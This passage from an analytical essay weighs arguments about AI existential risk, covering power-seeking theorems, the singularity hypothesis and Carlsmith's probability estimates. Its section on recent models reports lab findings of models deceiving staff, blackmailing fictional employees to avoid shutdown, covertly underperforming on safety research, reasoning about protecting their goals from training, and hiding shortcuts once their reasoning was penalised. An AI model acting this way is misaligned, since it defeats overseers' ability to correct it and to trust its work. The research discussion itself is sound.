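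The same idea applies to an off switch. Suppose a robot can let its owner shut it down or stay on and settle permanently in one of two rooms, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them and one of the rooms does in the other four, so staying on is optimal in four of the six.

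Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Roughly, if one action opens up a set of possible futures that includes a copy of everything another action offers, then for any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the first action as favour the second. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. In Pac-Man, for example, a player that maximises its long-run average reward would avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the usual score, because death leads to a single "game over" screen while survival leaves thousands of other possibilities.

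Sceptics had suggested that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human instincts onto them. The theorem answers this objection because it assumes nothing humanlike about the agent. But it applies only to optimal agents in finite worlds they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they cautioned that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their conclusion is conditional, but someone who read only the title could miss most of the conditions.

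### From the theorem to a takeover

Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorem in an argument for existential risk, one of which he calls premise shifting. The argument needs to show that AI systems would pursue enough power to disempower humanity, but the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Shutdown avoidance matters at a later stage of the argument, when someone suggests switching off a system that has turned against us. The technical meaning of "power" makes this difference easy to miss. An agent gains power in this sense whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow adds that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

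This objection slightly understates the scope of the theorem, which covers agents with almost any goals, not only those already seeking conquest. A machine that resists being switched off is a problem for its owners whatever its goals are. But resisting shutdown is still far from permanently defeating humanity, and the theorem does not show that the first leads to the second.

Another objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each one it does something like counting sheep. Suppose the robot from the earlier example has eight such states in addition to its two rooms. If we shuffle ten different rewards among the ten outcomes, the highest lands in Dreamland 80% of the time, so "most" reward functions now favour going there.

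A defender who accepts this result must also accept that engineers could make AI safer just by building a Dreamland. A defender could more sensibly reply that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then we can't predict how an agent will behave by counting states. The outside world does offer more variety than a switched-off computer, but this helps the defender only if the agent cares about that variety, so the argument needs a premise about what the agent values.

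Thorstad also argues that how an agent would act if its values were rearranged is little evidence of how it will actually act. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rob her, but that doesn't mean he came close to being that person. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, many more rearrangements would lead to crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

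Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so some rearrangements are more likely than others, but they thought a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking might still be hard to find. They may be right, but their claim is about how people train AI, which the theorem doesn't describe.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later addressed another weakness, the assumption that agents act optimally. It considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from their surroundings. The tendency to seek power does not require optimal choices, only that someone can redirect the decision-maker towards different goals by changing a setting. This makes the result much more general, but it doesn't establish which setting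 a real training process will produce.

Turner has since sharply criticized how people use his work. On May 16, 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that described the paper as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thinks it gave a badly unrealistic picture of reward. In modern training, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and a system trained this way need not pursue reward at all. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he complained that the word "reward" misleads people by suggesting something desirable, and called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He worried that people in Washington were asking for policies based on such arguments.

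The essay quotes a parallel argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. A neural network trained on a sample of four-digit additions can solve additions it has never seen. But if we reasoned by counting, we would expect neural networks to memorise their training examples and learn nothing general, because nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers on new ones.

The criticism in Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* doesn't cover systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous. A commenter asked him about training an AI for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions until it learned to pursue goals in general. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", though he didn't think it would obviously end in disaster. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks, which is closer to that case than to the chatbots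 he was mainly defending.

### Unstated premises in public debate

Most people who argue about AI in public don't list their premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to identify them in *Why They Disagree*, a study first posted in December 2025. It covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme with many guests from AI research and business. Two language models separately broke each guest's statements about AI risk into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement, and recorded whether the guest had stated it or left it implicit.

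Of the 1,943 conclusions identified, 76% relied on at least one unstated premise. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out about a third of their causal claims, 40% of their definitions and 42.5% of their value judgements. These omissions are a problem for the first two tests of clarity, because listeners cannot check a premise they never hear, and cannot tell whether two speakers mean the same thing by a word neither defines.

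One example compares two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Yampolskiy said that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like building a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software that never had a bug. The models added a premise he had left out, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. LeCun expected AI to advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thought that good AI systems would help contain bad ones. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how the technology would develop and whether people could recover from its failures.

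Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the debate on existential risk. They compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the disagreements that caused the others. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11% values. If that is right, evidence could settle much of the dispute. In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs contradicted each other directly. Some of that disagreement seemed to be about what counts as a real relationship, although there were too few examples to be sure.

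The figures for unstated premises need some caution because the models filled gaps on the assumption that each speaker was coherent, so the results may include better arguments than the speakers had in mind. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, but nobody asked the guests whether they accepted the premises the models had added. Koçak and colleagues also did not try to judge whether any of the premises were true.

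### What clarity cannot do

A clear argument can still be wrong. The counting argument about memorisation is easy to follow, but its conclusion is false. An argument that relies on a correct proof can also be wrong. An official could check every line of the power-seeking theorem and find no mistake, because the doubtful assumption comes later, when somebody treats every rearrangement of rewards as an equally likely outcome of training.

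A vague worry can also be right. Carlsmith begins with the familiar argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so we should be careful about building anything more intelligent than ourselves. He calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight", because chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate, and because chimpanzees did not design us, whereas we will design our successors. He still thinks some of the worry is justified. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists many gaps in the usual argument, but warns that a gap is "not necessarily unfillable".

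Thorstad argues that the unprecedented political concern about existential risk from AI should have a correspondingly strong argument behind it. This is a fair demand to make of people who want expensive or coercive measures. But he shows only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, not that it is false. If an engineer tells a minister that a dam "doesn't sound right", the minister has heard hardly any argument but should still send someone to inspect the dam, though evacuating the valley would require a better argument.

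## Plausible premises and the evidence for them

After finding the premises an argument depends on, a reader still has to decide how far to believe them. Authors often make this harder by showing that something is possible and then writing as if they had shown that it will happen.

### Grades of possibility

The word "could" covers claims of very different strength. Suppose someone says that an AI system could redesign itself over a weekend and become a thousand times better at research. They might mean that this is:

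- **conceivable:** they can describe it without contradicting themselves;
- **physically possible:** no law of nature rules it out;
- **technically feasible:** people could make it happen with tools and resources they have or could get in time;
- **plausible:** there is positive evidence that it will happen, enough that a well-informed person would take it seriously even while betting against it;
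- **probable:** it is more likely than not.

Each grade needs its own kind of evidence. An engineer can show that something is feasible by building a prototype, but whether it is plausible also depends on what people will choose to do. Any rich country could build a solid stone pyramid bigger than the one at Giza, but nobody expects one to. A premise doesn't have to be probable to matter, but it does need some evidence. It is sensible to insure a house against a fire that will probably never happen because there is evidence that houses catch fire.

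People can move an argument up this list without noticing, for example by treating the lack of a refutation as support. Bostrom suggested that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) agrees that this is possible but says Bostrom gives no evidence to take it from "bare possibility to scientific plausibility".

Another way is to string together words like "may" and "could". In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal philosopher John Danaher quotes Bostrom's summary of his case. The first superintelligence "may" shape the future of life, "could easily" have goals unlike ours, and "would likely" have reasons to gather resources without limit. Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily" be rapid extinction. This is stronger than his first premise allows, because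 if the machine only *may* have that much power, then extinction only *may* follow. Bostrom argues for a stronger first premise elsewhere in his book, but a minister who reads only the summary would not know that the conclusion needs one.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The singularity hypothesis is a good test of these distinctions because the philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument for it unusually carefully. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out this argument as premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as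 that person is beyond a mouse.

1. Unless a defeater prevents it, people will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, with the same exception.
4. So, if no defeater gets in the way, AI++ will arrive within centuries or a little later.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

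Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and if we can simulate it closely enough, the simulation will behave as intelligently as we do. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He admits that someone could resist these arguments by holding that the mind is partly non-physical or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

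The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because parents have no easy way to make it produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Companies now build AI by machine learning, and their systems have kept improving as they extended the training, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

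The argument depends most on its third premise. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers. If that makes it at least 10% better at designing machines, its successor will be another 10% better, and so on. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He says the most promising way to resist the whole argument is to deny this thesis.

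If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also considers a case in which the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, so that the machines never get more than about 21% ahead of where they began, however many generations they build. Both cases start with the same 10% improvement, so we could not tell from that first step which case we were in.

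Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis, despite its importance. He says that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. In 2012, he expressed mild disappointment that none of the scholars who had commented on his article had focused on the thesis.

The exception for defeaters also means that nobody can cite the argument to show that superintelligence is inevitable and a ban would be pointless. Chalmers's premises are mainly about what people and machines will be *able* to build. He gets from there to what they *will* build by assuming that nothing stops them. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, such as disinclination or active prevention, which would include a government ban.

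### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may reach roughly human intelligence. He objects to what is supposed to happen next, and he starts by showing how fast the growth would have to be. In Bostrom's model,

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further gain. If a system's contribution to design grows in step with its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps quite slowly. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that the growth rate is proportional to the square of intelligence. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

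This kind of growth, called hyperbolic, has misled people before. Thorstad mentions a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing hyperbolically.

He gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow so fast for so long:

1. The claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one.
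3. One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If you speed up nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm but can't speed up the rest, the whole thing runs at most ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings or weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

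He also thinks that Chalmers's Turing example fails. It covers only one moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show whether high growth would last. He argues that Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. He rejects Bostrom's evidence too. Bostrom cited the regular doubling of computing capacity as if the effort behind it had been constant, but by 2014 sustaining the doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971.

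That last example also supports the other side. Chips kept improving for four decades even though ideas were getting harder to find, because companies kept adding researchers and money. Harder ideas slow progress only if research effort fails to keep up, and under the singularity hypothesis, AI would supply that effort. So the dispute depends on whether AI adds research labour faster than the remaining problems get harder. Thorstad's examples from drugs and farming can't settle this, because human researchers did that work and what they produced couldn't do research itself.

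The bottleneck argument survives this reply better, since a million AI researchers would still have to wait for a factory to make their chips.

His fifth reason is the weakest. Every 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so when a rating rises steadily, the odds of beating that opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers had made the general point that if his own argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. Whether intelligence "grows exponentially" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, and a policymaker would do better to ask what the systems will be able to do and when.

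### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, meaning the probability someone gives it before considering the evidence at hand. The definition is clear but doesn't specify whose prior to use.

Two advisers can see the same evidence, follow Thorstad's principle exactly, and still give a minister opposite advice. Suppose the evidence is 20 times more likely if rapid self-improvement is coming than if it isn't. An adviser who began by thinking it 1% likely should now put the probability at about 17%, while one who began at 20% should now be at about 83%.

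Each side can present the other's claim as the surprising one. Thorstad compares AI with other things that grew quickly, such as populations and chip densities, most of which levelled off. Chalmers had already argued that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach, or nearly reach, the upper limit of intelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats continued progress as the ordinary expectation. He describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities and says that if it goes on, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, though he adds that this is not certain.

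Nobody has the authority to settle who bears the burden of proof, but people disagree less when they say exactly which claim they mean. It would not be very surprising if AI became better than the best humans at most kinds of research, because nothing suggests that human brains are as good as thinking machines can get. Growth by a factor of a thousand within months would be much more surprising, since it requires many improvements in a row with no serious delay. Evidence for the first claim is only weak evidence for the second. Sceptics also need evidence for the specific claim they make. Almost everyone accepts that growth will probably slow eventually, but the claim that it will slow before AI becomes dangerous requires evidence about where the limit lies. Chalmers also puts a burden on both sides, requiring proponents to argue that there are no serious obstacles and opponents to say which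 obstacle they expect.

### The growth premise in 2026

Thorstad and Chalmers had to argue mostly from analogies. There is now some direct evidence about whether AI speeds up AI research, but it is mixed.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organisation. We would expect these results from Thorstad's bottleneck argument, because writing code is one step in AI research, and automating it has a limited effect while people still have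 to decide what to try and check the results.

On November 29, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is less of a reversal from seven weeks earlier than it sounds, because the article describes AI systems *helping* scientists to design, train and debug successor systems, whereas the UK AI Security Institute uses the term for the full automation of AI research. A lab can depend heavily on AI help without speeding up, if the help only makes up for problems getting harder. The remark is also weaker evidence than the October figures, since an executive made it in an interview and gave no measurement. It would be careless to tell a minister that Google had confirmed recursive self-improvement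 without explaining which kind.

The strongest evidence for acceleration concerns Anthropic. The AI Futures Project used METR's estimates to calculate that the company is already progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. If that is right, the feedback Good imagined has begun in at least one laboratory, which no one could have claimed when Chalmers wrote. Amodei had also said in January that AI was already substantially accelerating Anthropic's work on the next generation of models.

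The Google and Anthropic findings may both be correct, because the companies may use AI differently and the two estimates measure different things. A steady rise in an index is also hard to interpret without knowing its scale, as with chess ratings. Even the higher figure falls well short of the singularity hypothesis. It describes one company over a short period, with people still directing the work. It would support the proportionality thesis only if further speed-ups at least as large followed through many generations of models. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example applies here too, because one cannot tell from a single point where a curve is going.

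Researchers could get better evidence by measuring the speed-up for several successive models at several companies, to see whether it keeps growing when computing power stays the same. They could also track the share of work that still needs a person. A fall in Google's share from 88% to 10% would make the sceptics' case much stronger if progress hardly changed, and much weaker if progress accelerated sharply.

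Some policy arguments depend on the growth premise more than others. Bostrom needs very rapid growth to argue that a single project could come to dominate the world before anyone reacted. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking doesn't assume explosive growth, but Thorstad points out that Carlsmith then has to explain how AI would overcome people who had more time to notice and respond. Thorstad also gives the example of a proposal that AI companies commit to sharing enormous future profits. If runaway growth is near, this is among the most urgent issues in politics. If it isn't, the proposal is still worthwhile but can wait longer.

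### Clean stories and unintended goals

Warnings about superintelligence also depend on a premise about what it would want. The traditional argument for this premise is instrumental convergence. Amodei describes a version based on training, in which a model learns to complete many different tasks, finds that gaining power helps with all of them, and applies that lesson in the real world.

He thinks people who find this conclusive are mistaking a vague conceptual argument for proof. In his view, people who don't build AI systems every day tend to underestimate "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". His main example is the assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and "personas" from the text they learn from, and that later training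 seems mostly to select among these.

Amodei still accepts a more moderate argument. Training produces many strange behaviours that nobody wanted. Some will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, so a sufficiently capable model could endanger humanity even if nobody can say in advance how it would go wrong. For instance, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that people deserve to die because they eat animals. On the scale above, he denies that catastrophe is probable from first principles but considers it plausible. Accordingly, he supports laws that make companies disclose what they find, and stronger rules if stronger evidence appears.

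In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Amodei's picture of "doomers" a strawman and objects to the claim that they think AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity. He also asks how anyone could discuss Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" without sounding like science fiction. He says Amodei's dismissal of instrumental convergence combines "it's complicated" with an appeal to authority. If years in the laboratory have taught Amodei that the predictions about superintelligence will fail in ways that are good for us, Häggström argues, Amodei should explain the reasoning.

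Häggström's demand is fair, because outsiders can't check an intuition about how models behave. But he overlooks the reasoning that Amodei gives. The finding about personas is an objection to a specific assumption, and other researchers can test it. Its weakness is that it comes from today's models, and Amodei himself says that models become more coherent as they learn to do longer tasks. Also, if models are as unpredictable as Amodei describes, nobody can work out from first principles whether a superintelligence would be hostile or friendly.

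### What recent models have done

Researchers now have some experimental evidence as well as stories. Amodei describes laboratory tests in which Claude, Anthropic's model, deceived Anthropic employees after being given training data suggesting that the company was evil. It also sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. Critics say that such tests trap the model into misbehaving. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that engineers recognise only afterwards. In one experiment that used real training environments, Claude learned to cheat after being told not to, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and became destructive in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling it that cheating was allowed.

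In a subtler case, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research and didn't say so (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, 2026). On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. The poor work was associated with ethical doubts about the task, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

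This supports the claim that training can produce concealed behaviour that the developer did not intend. It doesn't show that the model wanted power or had one lasting goal that it would pursue everywhere. The model's scruples seem to have contributed to its disobedience, which complicates the hope, raised in Thorstad's work on instrumental convergence, that an AI's other values would restrain it. A model with good values and strong opinions might refuse a task openly, but it might also do the task badly in secret.

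Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI for deception, reported a different warning sign in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would affect later models. This matters because theorists had long predicted that a capable system would try to protect its goals from change. However, GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, and it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, which is a reasonable inference, but the observation doesn't confirm it.

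Together these findings make it much harder to dismiss unintended goals as purely theoretical. But to predict a hostile superintelligence, one must also assume that such tendencies will become stronger and more consistent as models improve, that they will include a desire for control over people, and that developers will fail to remove them.

### If good behaviour might be an act

Bostrom warned that passing every safety test might be weak evidence that a model is safe, because an unfriendly AI could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. He called this the treacherous turn.

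Danaher compared Bostrom's argument to one that some religious believers make. When critics say that a good God would not permit pointless suffering, "sceptical theists" answer that God may have reasons beyond our understanding. This protects their belief, but it also makes it unclear whether we should rescue a dying child, because we can't tell whether the child's suffering serves some greater good. Similarly, if an AI's good behaviour can always be a pretence, we can never learn from experience that an AI is safe. A system might even hide its intelligence, and Danaher wondered, not very seriously, whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson was already doing so.

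Danaher saw two ways to respond. We could call the result absurd and go back to trusting careful tests, as we do with other technology. Or we could accept it and conclude that Bostrom hadn't gone far enough, and that we should shut down all AI research and hope it wasn't too late. He did not choose between them, but wanted people in the debate to settle how likely a scenario has to be before it counts.

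Current research shows that pretence is a real possibility. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, the model behaved worse. Developers now look for such pretence, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

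But the same research weakens the claim that no observation could reassure us. By changing what the model believed, Anthropic's researchers learned something they could not see in its outward behaviour. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the poor safety work, but researchers found the gap by comparing matched tasks.

A passed test should reassure us less if a deceptive model could easily pass it. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and that an honest model would pass 99% of the time. A pass lowers our estimate of the chance of deception to about 18.5% if a deceptive model would pass 90% of the time, and to about 7% if it would pass 30% of the time.

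Probability theory also rules out the extreme form of the objection. If bad behaviour on a test would make us more worried, good behaviour must make us at least slightly less worried. Anyone who cites the OpenAI result as evidence of danger must therefore accept that a model without such a gap would have been somewhat reassuring.

Developers can destroy this kind of evidence by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google cites this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its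 reasoning.

None of this shows whether such methods would work on a superintelligence. Bostrom expected a clever enough system to realise that people might be monitoring its internal workings and to disguise its thoughts. Researchers also know only about the cases they caught, so they can't tell how many went unnoticed. Amodei said in an interview that if a "country of geniuses" existed in a datacenter, "we would know it". Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its abilities.

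That reply is a reasonable warning against complacency. If supporters use it to argue for a permanent ban, they should say what evidence would persuade them to lift the ban. One example would be a method for examining a model's internal workings that reliably exposes deception that researchers have deliberately planted. If they can't name any such evidence, their case no longer depends on what researchers learn about AI, and they should tell policymakers so.

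## Chains of premises and the chance that the argument is wrong

An argument can have only plausible premises and still have a conclusion that is probably false. If it needs five premises and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about a third. With ten premises, it drops to 11%.

These calculations assume that the premises are independent, which is rarely true. Suppose a hospital's mains supply fails on one winter night in 100, and its backup generator fails to start in one test out of ten. Multiplying the two gives one night in 1,000 without any power. But storms cause most of the mains failures, and they also flood the basement where the generator is kept. If the generator fails on half of the nights when the mains are down, the hospital will have no power on one night in 200.

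The general rule for three premises is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the bar means "given that". To estimate the last factor, you have to imagine a world in which A and B have already happened and ask what else would probably be true there. This can raise a figure, as in the hospital, or lower it. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, that would suggest that engineers couldn't control them, but it might also frighten governments into acting before things got worse.

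### Carlsmith's 5%

In 2021, Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a conditional probability of this kind.

| Premise, in brief | Probability given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than tempting, unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
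| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the six figures is below 40%, yet the product is about 5%.

Carlsmith gave only 40% to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still be tempted to deploy, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. He gave a higher figure to the next premise, that unsafe systems would cause over a trillion dollars of damage, because if the first three premises are true, systems that are both tempting and unsafe probably already exist. His figure for humans then losing control is lower, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but far less severe than the end of human control.

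He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His lowest and highest reasonable figures gave overall probabilities of about 1% and about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note putting the overall probability above 10%, but he didn't revise the six figures to match, so readers can't tell which premise he had changed his mind about.

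Someone who now expects such systems within a few years would raise the first figure almost to 100%, which by itself brings the total to about 8%. But they would also have to change the later figures, because one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope was that researchers might have 50 years to learn how to control these systems' goals.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same six premises. By May 2023, their combined estimates were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their overall estimate was 1%. They were more worried than Carlsmith that people would build unsafe systems, but far more confident that people would recover from the results.

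### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks this way of estimating tends to give numbers that are too low, and calls the mistake the multiple stage fallacy. His best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed the stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him very little chance. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky suggests that Silver judged the later stages by what he believed at the start, when he should have asked what he would believe about Trump and the world after watching Trump win for months.

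Knowing about overconfidence can make this worse, according to Arbital's online reference article *Multiple stage fallacy*. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, followed by a 90% chance of getting through the convention. A careful person who had read that 90% predictions often fail might have been unwilling to go as high as 90% for the second step, and so reached a total that was too low.

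Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made this objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will put each stage near 50%. Three stages then give about 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own figures for a three-premise version of the argument came to 77%. He guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower answer, and it gave 69%.

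He also showed that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take the problem seriously. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, it is right to multiply the probabilities of the separate events. Packing such a prediction into one premise would hide how much it requires. He thought the argument about AI needs at least three separate claims: that the systems will arrive, that making them safe is hard, and that people will fail to do it. He was less sure that survival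 needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might survive with less than 20 years' warning.

Carlsmith's reply suggests asking, for each stage in a list, whether the outcome could still happen without it. If it could, the stage isn't a requirement, and multiplying by its probability makes the estimate too low.

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any fallacy must be in the numbers people put into it. One way to check is to ask people for an overall estimate too. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their median answers. The gap may point to a fallacy, but medians can fail to multiply to the overall figure even when every forecaster is consistent. Carlsmith's three-premise version also came to about 5%, but he had tried to make his versions agree, so their agreement is little evidence either way.

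Splitting an argument into more premises probably lowers some estimates, but it can't explain most of the disagreement about AI. It lowered Soares's estimate by eight percentage points, while he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart. In the three-premise version, Carlsmith gave 35% to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build than tempting, unsafe ones, and 20% to the claim that the unsafe ones would then cause a catastrophe. Soares gave 95% to each. A minister deciding between them would learn more by asking about those two claims than by arguing about the number of premises.

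### Several routes to the same outcome

A chain of premises describes only one way for something to happen. If there are several ways, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 minus the chance that none does. For three independent ways with a 10% chance each, this is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Carlsmith called his 5% a lower bound for this reason, and so did the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, for example, or build one out of scientific curiosity despite having little incentive to. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for cases like these. His figure also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to do terrible things. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition of a risk can give readers a false sense of security unless the author also estimates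 the wider risk.

Routes are often less independent than they look. If all three of the routes above require an AI that can deceive the people monitoring it, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and their combined probability may be much closer to 10% than to 27%.

Listing many routes to an outcome can also inflate the estimate of its probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* treats this as the mirror image of the fallacy Yudkowsky described. Suppose someone lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a disaster, each with a true probability of 0.5%. The total should be about 5%. If they assign 5% to each one because anything smaller feels overconfident, they get a total of about 40%.

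### Which average?

People are also unsure of the individual factors. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates argued that forecasters go wrong by using a single best guess for each factor and ignoring the uncertainty around it.

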